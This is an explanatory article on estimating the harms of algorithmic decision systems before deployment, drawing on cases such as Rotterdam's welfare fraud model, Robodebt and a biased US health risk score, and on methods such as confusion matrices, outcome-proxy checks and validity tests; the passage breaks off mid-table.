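# Measuring the harms of algorithmic decision systems before deployment

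## Harm from algorithmic decisions and why it is usually found afterwards

Algorithmic decision systems are software whose scores, rankings or classifications make or shape decisions about people, together with the staff and rules that act on the output. Banks use them to make lending decisions, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and public agencies to select benefit claims to investigate. They can harm people by wrongly taking money from them, wrongly refusing them help, or treating those who share a protected characteristic worse than others. A protected characteristic is a trait covered by discrimination law, such as race, sex or disability. In several well-known public cases, the harm became clear only after the system had processed thousands of people, and recipients, lawyers and reporters did much to expose it. Measuring harm before deployment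 means estimating it while the organisation can still change the system or drop it. The methods come from statistics, field trials, auditing and the impact assessments that planners already used for projects such as housing developments and pipelines.

### From a record to a consequence

Between 2017 and 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a statistical model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model and described how it worked. The model used 315 facts about each person, such as age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' judgements, including comments on physical appearance. Developers had trained it on people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud" (honest mistakes counted as fraud). Training produced 500 decision trees, each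 a branching set of up to nine questions that ends in a number. The software combined those numbers and rescaled the result into a risk score between 0 and 1.

Someone has to set a threshold before a risk score can be used to make decisions. Rotterdam ranked benefit recipients by score, treated the top 10 percent as high risk, and investigated about 1,000 people in an average year. A stricter threshold would have meant fewer investigations but more undetected errors, so setting it was as much a policy decision as a statistical one. Officials decided what happened to the people selected. Some had to send in bank statements, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to a benefit cut, a large repayment demand or the loss of the benefit.

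Some systems don't use a learned score. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a fixed formula to tax records and sent out debt notices based on the result. Such systems still follow the same sequence: they run a calculation on personal data, compare the result with a cut-off, and take an action that affects a person.

### An example in round numbers

A hypothetical city uses a system to flag benefit applications for investigation. It receives 10,000 applications a year, 8,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from people in group B. The city's records show errors in 800 of group A's applications and 400 of group B's. A group's base rate is the share of its cases in which the predicted outcome is true, which here is 10 percent for A and 20 percent for B. The system flags 840 applications from group A, 480 of them correctly, and 400 from group B, 240 of them correctly.

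| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (flagged, with an error) | 480 | 240 | 720 |
| False positives (flagged, no error) | 360 | 160 | 520 |
| False negatives (not flagged, with an error) | 320 | 160 | 480 |
| True negatives (not flagged, no error) | 6,840 | 1,440 | 8,280 |
| All applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call this four-way count a confusion matrix. "Positive" means only that the system flagged the application, and "true" means that the flag, or its absence, was correct. A false positive puts an applicant through a needless investigation, while a false negative costs the city money or leaves an applicant with an overpayment that grows until somebody notices it.

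The table also depends on knowing the correct answer for every application, including the 8,760 that the system did not flag. Real agencies seldom have all of these answers.

### Harm, impact and metric

The count of 520 false positives is a metric, a number computed from a system's inputs, outputs or outcomes. If an official enters it on an assessment form under "unnecessary investigations per year", it becomes an impact, which is what an assessment records as the system's effect. The harm is what happens to the 520 applicants. One misses a rent payment while the city holds up the claim, another loses a day's wages to attend an interview, and a third only gets a phone call.

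Harm also depends on what the system is compared with. If the city used to choose 1,240 applications a year by lot for investigation, about 1,091 of them would have contained no error, so the system spares about 571 applicants a needless investigation. Most of the reduction is in group A, where needless investigations fall from about 893 to 360, while in group B they fall only from about 198 to 160. Compared with investigating nobody, all 520 of the system's needless investigations are new harm. An estimate of harm is therefore ambiguous unless it names the alternative.

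Impact assessors in other fields also compare a world with the project to a world without it. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), write that this makes assessment "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor". Their main claim is that impacts are proxies for harms. The parties to an assessment choose quantities they can measure and act on, and these may differ from what people suffer. An environmental assessor, for example, estimates how much pollution a project will add to a river but does not measure the harms, which are illness, inedible crops and the loss of a clean waterway. Linking the pollution to those harms takes chemists who know how a toxin moves through groundwater, clinicians who know what it does to the body, and psychologists who know how it affects children's learning.

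Error rates on test data are the convenient proxies for harm in algorithmic systems. Metcalf and colleagues consider them essential to an assessment but not enough on their own. Their starkest example is the human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 on its role in Myanmar. The assessors followed the accepted guidelines and listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and free expression, but did not mention the refugee crisis in which some 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

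They also describe a circular problem, the "assessor's regress": an assessment is adequate if it detects the possible harms, but the assessment is itself the means of finding out what those harms are. They propose that a body with authority to demand changes, drawing on several kinds of expertise and on the people affected, should agree when the list of harms is long enough. Their argument is conceptual, based on the history of impact assessment and a handful of cases, and they don't measure how far a typical metric departs from the harm it represents. Their argument does suggest that whoever reports a number should say which harm it represents and why the two should rise and fall together.

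Some harms barely show up in a confusion matrix. Researchers commonly separate harms of allocation, where a person loses a resource or an opportunity, from harms of representation, where a system demeans a group or reinforces a stereotype about it. Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI and society, popularised the distinction in a 2017 lecture. Poor service is often listed as a further kind of harm. For example, the audit project Gender Shades found that commercial facial analysis software made the most mistakes on the faces of darker-skinned women. An agency's accounts record lost benefits, but not the harm of treating an applicant who made an honest mistake as a suspected fraudster. In the invented city, that applicant counts as a true positive and therefore as a success for the system.

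### Four harms and the people who found them

**The Dutch childcare benefits scandal.** For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare allowance fraud and demanded the money back. Parents and their lawyers contested individual cases. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of a group of families, and from 2018 reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten revealed the scale of the scandal. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

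In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a machine learning model helped to select parents for investigation. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the model for taking into account whether a recipient was a Dutch national, though Lighthouse Reports notes that the extent of the model's role remains unclear. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) links the scandal to a fraud-signalling database that the tax authority ran from 2013 to 2020, which held entries on "non-western appearance" and on donations to mosques. The paper puts the number of people wrongly accused at 26,000, with people of migrant background over-represented.

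**Robodebt.** Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the income welfare recipients reported with the income employers reported to the tax office. Staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, using legal powers where necessary to get payroll records from employers. From 2015 the department stopped asking employers for these records, and in 2016 it automated the process and planned about 783,000 interventions for one financial year. If a recipient did not reply or left gaps, the system spread the tax-office figure evenly across the period of employment and calculated a debt from the average, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn's (2017) report as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman.

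An invented example shows the flaw. A student earns $13,000 in half a year of work, then claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. The employer's return shows the job as lasting all year. Averaging assigns the student $500 in each of 26 fortnights, which creates a debt for the 13 fortnights in which the student earned nothing. Ms H, a complainant in Glenn's report, left her job in November 2010. The system averaged her pay over the whole financial year, and the department sent her a debt notice for $5,874.53, which it later reduced to zero.

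Recipients and whistleblowers began to speak publicly in December 2016 and January 2017, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* to a later inquiry. Complaints to the ombudsman about the welfare agency rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. Yet after examining the business rules, Glenn said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate based on the information the department held. But in 2023 a royal commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to the summary in *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024) from APRA, Australia's prudential regulator.

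Even then, counts of the people harmed differed. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, but in the same article a minister spoke of 433,000 victims. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000. None of these totals captures the evidence that mothers gave to the commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes that evidence.

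Rotterdam paused its model in 2021 after external, government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results, according to reporters in an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Two years later, the reporters ran the model themselves. They found that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to exceed the high-risk threshold as people with good Dutch, with other recorded characteristics held equal. When they gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the opposite profile. Because the city withheld the outcomes of past investigations, Lighthouse Reports could show who received high scores but could not compare how often the model was wrong about each group.

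CNAF, the French family benefits agency, scores recipient households for the risk that it has overpaid them and uses the scores to choose whom to check. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the source code of older versions of the scoring system and published an analysis in November 2023. *Le Monde* followed with its own investigation in December. Both reported that signs of poverty, such as low income or receipt of minimum-income support, raised a household's score.

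CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. Rotterdam's files included a script designed to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. It compared the share of each gender, age group, district and relationship status in the top-scoring tenth, but the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the script. Rotterdam also said that later internal assessments found bias, that it changed the model's variables four times, and that it withdrew the model when it could not remove the bias.

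### Why it is hard to count harm in advance

Before a system launches, the outcomes that would show whether it causes harm have not happened. An agency can run a pilot, but a short one captures only the results that appear quickly. In Robodebt's 2015 pilot, 69.6 percent of interventions produced a debt, the average debt was $2,546.21, and about 2 percent of cases went to appeal. A scheme could produce those figures whether or not it calculated debts correctly. Half of the recipients who made contact chose to go ahead on the tax-office figures, but one of Glenn's later cases suggests that some may not have understood how the system would use them. Mr S, a casual security guard, accepted the figure on his screen because it was his correct annual income, and did not know that the system would average it. His debt of $3,777.43 later fell to zero.

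Agencies can use existing records in place of the missing outcomes, but earlier decisions shaped those records. Rotterdam's training data came partly from anonymous tips and from campaigns against particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the data had a fraud label, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880, and age was the model's most important input. The fraud label is also an outcome proxy, a recorded quantity used as a substitute for what the agency wants to know, and it may reflect where investigators looked as much as what recipients did.

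The people affected also cannot easily assemble the evidence. A wrongly flagged applicant in group B of the invented city knows of one needless investigation. Somebody needs all 10,000 records to learn that the system flags 20 percent of group B and 10.5 percent of group A. Successful appeals do not necessarily expose a pattern either, as Robodebt showed. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, individual recipients persuaded a tribunal to reject income averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance rulings with wide implications, and that the agency set up a system for identifying them.

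Outsiders can take years to gather the records themselves. Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that six years passed between the Rotterdam model's deployment and a full public account of it. The reporters spent nearly two of those years acquiring the material, and they got the training data only because the city had accidentally left it in the code behind some charts.

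The same output can do different amounts of damage depending on what staff do with it. In the interim version of Robodebt, which staff ran by hand, every recipient who responded spoke to a compliance officer, who could hear their explanation and enter the right figures. The automated version sent people to a website, and until January 2017 its letters gave no telephone number for the compliance team. Glenn thought that the project's managers had missed the significance of this change. Because of it, they could learn little about the automated version's risks from running the manual one, although both averaged income in the same way.

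People and institutions also adjust once a system is running. Van Schie and colleagues suggest that some people in the Netherlands who are entitled to benefits have stopped applying for fear of investigation. New applicants can also differ from past ones. Using past cases, Amsterdam corrected a welfare model for bias against non-Dutch applicants, but in a live pilot in 2023 the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often, according to Lighthouse Reports.

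### Collingridge's dilemma and the four cases

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the standard version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its social consequences well enough to know what to change. By the time the consequences are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He put little faith in better forecasting and advised decision-makers to prefer options that would be cheap to correct if they proved wrong.

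A benefits model is easier to understand than the large technologies Collingridge had in mind, because it runs on records the agency already holds about people it already deals with. This raises the question of how much of the harm in the four cases could have been found by checking those records before launch.

Robodebt is the clearest example of a harm that could have been found before deployment. The department's compliance officers had spent years calculating debts from actual fortnightly pay. An analyst could have taken a few hundred finished cases, recalculated each with averaged income, and compared the results. The old cases were the most suspicious mismatches, so the error would not have been exactly the same size in the wider population, but it would have been hard to miss. The department told Glenn that it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low. Peter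 Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed departmental data for the royal commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings across a whole year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours and especially for students. He told ANU Reporter that the scheme's inconsistency with long-standing policy "should have been obvious from the start" (*Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*).

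Some officials foresaw problems. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations that the proposal was going forward without testing with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". The commission also heard of "definitive" legal advice that the scheme should not proceed without changes, according to SBS's *Legal advice showed the robodebt scheme needed changes to proceed*. The legal magazine LSJ reports that the proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose the intended use of averaging. The people who decided did not receive knowledge that existed or was easy to get, so the difficulty of predicting the future explains little here.

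Rotterdam had the model, the data and a script that compared groups. Running the script before launch would have shown which groups were over-represented among the high scores. It would have been harder to check whether the model was also wrong more often about some groups. The best material for that was the city's random sample of investigations, if it was large enough. Van Schie and colleagues argue that the bias was visible in the list of inputs alone, because language requirements, age at first childbirth and number of children, read against the history of Dutch welfare policy, pointed to migrant mothers. They add that statistical tests like the ones the journalists ran are often difficult before a system is in service. That is true for outsiders but was much less true for the city.

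Anyone with the list of inputs can read it early, but van Schie and colleagues did so after the journalists had published. The list also does not show the size of an effect or, sometimes, its direction. When Lighthouse Reports changed only the recorded gender, the average score was almost 0.02 higher for women. In the real data, the gap between women and men was about half that, because differences in other characteristics partly offset the effect of gender. In a synthetic version of the data, the model flagged men slightly more often.

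Anyone who read the specification of the Dutch childcare benefits model would have seen, without any statistics, that nationality was an input. Much of the ruin that followed came from how the authority treated families after selecting them, including demanding that some repay a full year's allowance because of a small shortfall or a missing document. Checking the model would not have revealed this, but reviewing earlier recovery cases might have. CNAF had the scores and household records it needed to compare flagging rates for any characteristic it recorded. To find out how often the score was wrong, it would have needed to check households chosen at random.

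The dilemma also holds that late correction is difficult, which was truer of Robodebt than of Rotterdam's model. Robodebt ran for years after its flaw became public, and ended only once a court found it unlawful. Rotterdam altered its model repeatedly and then switched it off within about four years. Removing a scoring model is technically simple, and the resistance in Australia seems to have come from ministers who, according to the later government, dismissed or ignored the warnings.

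These four scandals are a skewed sample, however. They became scandals partly because files, code and bank records allowed someone to prove the harm afterwards, and such evidence is often available beforehand too. People who gave up on a claim or came away from an interview humiliated leave much less evidence. For harms like these, Collingridge's pessimism may be more justified.

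## Checking the outcome the system predicts

Anyone who tests a system on existing records has to treat one column of those records as the correct answer. If that column is wrong, the system can pass the test and still harm people. So the analyst's first check, before any statistics, is to write down what the decision-maker wants to know, what was recorded, and how the two can differ.

| Decision | What the decision-maker wants to know | What the data record | How the two can part |
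|---|---|---|---|
| Which benefit claims to investigate | Who is committing fraud | Which claims investigators found to be wrong | Honest mistakes count as fraud, and undetected fraud does not count |
| Which patients get extra care | Who needs care most | How much care each patient's insurer paid for | People who struggle to get care cost less |
| Whom to release before trial | Who would commit a crime | Whom the police arrest | Many crimes lead to no arrest, and some arrests are mistaken |
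| Whom to lend to | Who would repay | Which past borrowers repaid | Nobody knows what rejected applicants would have done |

The first row describes real practice. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as a proxy for fraud, according to Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. Some guidance now calls for this kind of record. For health data, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that documentation explain who chose the labels and how they produced them, and identify labels at high risk of bias, including proxies.

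### Health spending as a proxy for medical need

The best-known failure of an outcome proxy comes from American hospitals. Many run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. Such software scores about 200 million people a year in the United States, by industry estimates.

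*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital, using scores and health records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

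The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs showed that Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol at equal scores. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations for the difference, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

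They then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A hospital could not expect to reach 46.5 percent by changing the software alone, because the simulation used conditions recorded in the year that the score was supposed to predict. The researchers also trained three new models in the same way on different outcomes and tested them on patients held out of the training, and those results are a more realistic guide to what a hospital could expect.

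| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all spending in its top 3 percent | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in its top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the predicted outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, with a fairly small loss in the system's ability to identify expensive patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and spending, which reduced its measure of the bias by 84 percent.

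### Why accuracy tests could not reveal the fault

A common test of a risk score is calibration, which asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. For a score R and an outcome Y, the condition is

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

where E means the average. With spending as Y, the hospital's software roughly met it. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. With chronic conditions as Y, it failed. Both results are correct, but a developer who held only spending data could have calculated only the first. A more accurate model of spending would not have helped, because it would have reproduced the gap in spending more faithfully.

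Other routine checks would have missed the fault too. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those automatically selected, so a comparison of selection rates would have suggested that the software favoured them. In a comparison published in 2016, the Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer urges developers to check "a parity of predictions" before a product reaches patients, but this product would have come close to passing that check on its predictions of spending.

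Doctors' judgement corrected little of the harm. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who eventually enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 percent if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, which they call constructs. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct and not something else. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms studied in algorithmic fairness research come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure. They set out seven aspects of validity, the main ones of which apply to health spending as follows.

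| Test | Question | Health spending as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes: sicker people generally cost more |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the construct and nothing else? | No: spending also depends on access to care |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Partly: it rises with illness, but by less for Black patients |
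| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid tracking other things? | No: among equally ill patients, it varies with race |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Unequally: the same predicted cost goes with worse health in Black patients |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Sick Black patients lose places to healthier white ones |

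Jacobs and Wallach also ask that a measure be reliable, meaning it should give the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Britain's Universal Credit system failed this test. It added up each claimant's wages over a monthly period that began on the date of the claim. Someone paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned two salaries in one month, and then receive too little benefit. The developers could have found the flaw by moving the start date and recalculating.

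A hospital could have applied the content test without data, by asking what makes one patient cost more than another. For the predictive test, it would have needed only diagnoses it already had. But Jacobs and Wallach apply their list to failures that other people had already found, so their paper does not show how often a developer using the list would find a fault in advance. The tests also have no pass mark, so somebody still has to decide how much mismatch is acceptable.

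### Arrests and selective labels

Offending is even harder to measure than need for care, which a hospital can assess more accurately by examining patients. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. The definition leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will look riskier even if they offend at the same rate. Jacobs and Wallach point out that comparing COMPAS with another score trained on arrests would be falsely reassuring, because both have the same fault.

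Earlier decisions can also prevent an outcome from happening or from being recorded. A defendant held in jail before trial cannot miss the court date, so nobody learns whether that person would have turned up. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "selective labels" problem, a term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues whose main example was bail. Accuracy measured on such data applies only to the people whom earlier decision-makers released or approved. In lending, researchers have found that testing a model on approved applicants misrepresents both its accuracy and its fairness for all applicants.

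The difficulty is greatest for a system meant to improve on past decisions, because those decisions produced the data used to test it. D'Amour (2025) reports in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that Ben-Michael and colleagues have developed more rigorous methods for this situation and tried them on a criminal justice case.

In bail and lending data, it is at least clear which outcomes are missing. Benefit records can be more misleading, because an agency may record an unexamined application as error-free.

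### Hidden errors in the invented city

Suppose the figures for the invented city came from running its system on last year's applications, before launch. Staff had examined only some of those applications, and the files list the rest as correct. Of group A's 7,200 applications recorded as correct, 400 contained undiscovered errors. The system flagged 360 of the 7,200, and 200 of these flags were counted as false even though the applications did contain errors. Group B's records are accurate, perhaps because staff had always examined its applications more closely.

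| | Group A as recorded | Group A in truth | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 800 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Applications without an error | 7,200 | 6,800 | 1,600 |
| Flagged without an error | 360 | 160 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 2.4% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 57% | 81% | 60% |

The false positive rate is the share of error-free applications that the system flags. In the recorded figures, an error-free application from group B is twice as likely to be flagged as one from group A. The true ratio is more than four to one. In the last row, flags appear about equally accurate for both groups in the records, but in fact four in five flags are correct in group A, compared with three in five in group B.

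Hidden errors in group B would have skewed the comparison in the other direction. The city can't tell from its files which of these situations it is in. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the same point about medical records, where nobody can tell from observational data alone whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels.

### Remedies and their assumptions

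A conclusion that holds for several different proxies for an outcome is less likely to come from a fault in one of them, so Obermeyer and colleagues used both diagnoses and laboratory values. This method assumes that the proxies do not share a fault. Diagnoses and laboratory tests both require a clinic visit, and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits, so even these measures may have understated their illness. Similarly, convictions would be a weak check on arrests, because a conviction normally starts with an arrest.

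Adding more inputs does not correct a biased choice of outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that developers should use all the data they have, since a model will ignore whatever does not help. But when the outcome is biased, an input can help the model predict the bias. For example, a person's neighbourhood may improve predictions of arrest only because it shows where the police patrol.

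The city could draw 500 of group A's 7,200 supposedly correct applications at random and have experienced staff examine them. They should find about 28 errors, which would suggest a total of roughly 250 to 550 hidden errors. But the sample would include only about 25 of the 360 flagged applications, too few to correct the false positive rate reliably. It would be better to examine all 360 and a separate random sample of the rest. Group B's applications need to be checked the same way, since its records are only assumed to be accurate here.

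This remedy depends on the second examination being correct. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each human label as a measurement with its own error, which it divides into the difficulty of the case, the lasting habits of the person judging it, and temporary causes such as tiredness. Having two people examine each file would expose some of the errors caused by habit or tiredness, but not those that arise when everyone misreads an ambiguous rule in the same way. Re-examination also puts honest applicants through an investigation, and in some fields it is impossible, because re-examining a file cannot show, for example, what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

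**Sensitivity analysis.** An analyst who cannot collect better labels can calculate how wrong the existing ones would have to be to change the conclusion. If group A's records were accurate, its false positive rate would be 5 percent. For group B's rate to be that low, at least 85 of its 160 apparent false flags would have to be real errors that staff had missed. With 85, the rate would be (160 − 85) / (1,600 − 85), or just under 5 percent. Someone who knows how thoroughly staff check applications can judge whether that is plausible. The calculation doesn't reveal the true rate, and its usefulness depends on whether the analyst has considered a wide enough range of possibilities.

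### A statistical test of discriminant validity

Coston offers a test that a developer could run before launch without knowing the true outcome. The analyst names one or more acceptable proxies for what the system should predict, and one "impermissible" proxy it should not predict, such as race. The analyst then checks whether the score predicts the acceptable proxies better than the impermissible one.

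The analyst first converts the score into a separate probability for each outcome, using data set aside for the purpose, and then calculates how far each probability was from what happened to each person. If there are several acceptable proxies, the analyst ranks these errors within each person and averages the rank of the impermissible proxy, such as race, across people. The analyst then shuffles the outcome labels many times to find the average rank expected if the score predicted all the outcomes equally well. If the errors for race rank clearly larger than they do in the shuffled data, the system passes. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the score may be tracking race or the sample may be too small. An analyst who tests several models or several impermissible proxies must apply a stricter threshold to each.

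Coston tried the test on records of American law students. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7 percent of students, but not for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent. A second model, trained with a technique meant to remove information about race, did not pass for race either.

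The race result needs careful interpretation because 93 percent of the students were white. An uninformed guess that gives every student a 93 percent chance of being white scores about 0.25 on log loss, the error measure used here (lower is better), while an equally uninformed guess about above-median grades scores 0.69. Coston recalibrates the scores to stop differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but this advantage remains. A measure that does not depend on base rates still supports the concern about the first model. The first model's score ranked a random white student above a random non-white one 89 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the equivalent figure for first-year grades and 76 percent for the bar exam. The second model's failure is harder to interpret because its scores correlated less with race than with any of the acceptable proxies.

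Coston also tested whether COMPAS scores predict rearrest, which served as the acceptable proxy, better than they predict being under 25 or race. The scores failed the test for age, where the same caution about base rates applies. They narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. As Coston stresses, even a pass would not have shown whether rearrest is a good measure of offending.

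### How data scientists choose targets

These methods assume that people start with a construct and look for a good measure of it. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they more often started with the data they had. They tried a target, looked at the results, and adjusted or replaced it. They weighed validity alongside predictive performance, simplicity, cost, and whether the target would work elsewhere.

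Several interviewees had firm cut-offs for predictive performance but were more flexible about validity, especially when they thought the stakes were low. One used an AUC of 0.7 (the ranking measure above, on which 0.5 is chance) to decide whether a project should go ahead. An interviewee who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney disease, even though the inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the new outcome. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method and would not guide treatment. Another proposed predicting whether university applicants would reach a grade average of 3.0 because other teams had done so.

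Only one of the 15 described abandoning a project over a flaw that changing the target could not fix. That team's model was meant to find patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked ill, so the team had no evidence about everyone else, which is called a selective labels problem. The team caught it before launch by asking how patients had ended up in the data.

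The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, and none worked on benefits or policing, so the study cannot show how common these habits are. It still gives reviewers reason to ask which other targets a system's developers tried and why they dropped them. A target chosen because it was easy to predict deserves more suspicion than one chosen before anyone had seen the results. Liu and colleagues recommend settling the goals with the people concerned before looking at any data. The interviews suggest that many teams would find that hard, because they cannot collect new data to fit the goal.

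### Whether to predict at all

A better proxy may not be enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that it is often illegitimate to use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They object to the practice itself, so a developer cannot answer the objection just by improving a model's accuracy.

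Liu and colleagues review evidence that lends some support to the objection. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used machine learning and detailed survey data to predict outcomes such as eviction, job loss and school grades. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of simple models with a few well-chosen variables. Even an accurate prediction can be a poor guide to action. One American programme required unemployed people to attend employment services if a model predicted that they would claim benefits for a long time. A 2003 study found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

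The reply is that organisations have to make these decisions somehow, and their existing practice must be tested in the same way. Without a model, a judge relies on personal judgement and a housing office on priority categories. Judges also guess at the future, and their experience is subject to selective labels too, because they never learn what the people they detained would have done if released. Liu and colleagues cite a study of housing vouchers in which the priority categories reflected a loose mixture of values, including old ideas about who deserves help.

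This reply shows that refusing to use a model is not automatically fairer. Comparing a system with the practice it replaces is a matter of measurement, but people also disagree about what needs justifying. A rule that gives priority to families with children makes no forecast that could be wrong, and people can argue openly about whether it is fair. Anyone who uses a risk score has to defend it both as a forecast and as a reason for treating someone differently.

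The objection also applies more to some systems than to others. When the invented city scores an application, the error is either already there or not, and a careful examination can usually determine which. But whether a defendant will commit a crime next year is not yet a fact about that person, and if the judge orders detention, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right.

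## Comparing groups when group membership is not recorded

Comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many organisations do not record this. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that American lenders are not allowed to collect the race of people applying for credit cards, car loans or student loans. American health insurers do not know the race of most of their members, partly because collecting it is expensive and partly because people fear discrimination if they answer. In Europe, data protection law restricts records of ethnicity, religion and health, including most information about disability.

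A system can disadvantage a group even if it is given no data on who belongs to it. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had no race input and still passed over sick Black patients. If Rotterdam had deleted every mention of migration from its data, the scores for poor command of Dutch would still have singled out migrants. Some organisations regard the missing data as a safeguard, since a system cannot use a characteristic it is not given, but deleting a characteristic leaves its correlates in place and removes the simplest way to measure their effect.

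Not recording group membership can also make predictions worse for everyone. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) gives an example where the same fact about borrowers indicates different levels of risk in two groups. A lender who knows each borrower's group can identify the good risks in both. Without that information, the lender has to judge borrowers by their average risk across the two groups, which is too high, and so refuses everyone.

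### Asking, linking and inferring

| Option | What it requires | How the result can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people | A voluntary question, with answers hidden from whoever decides the case | People who distrust the organisation may not reply |
| Link to other records | A shared identifier, or names and addresses, and legal authority | The people who match may differ from those who don't |
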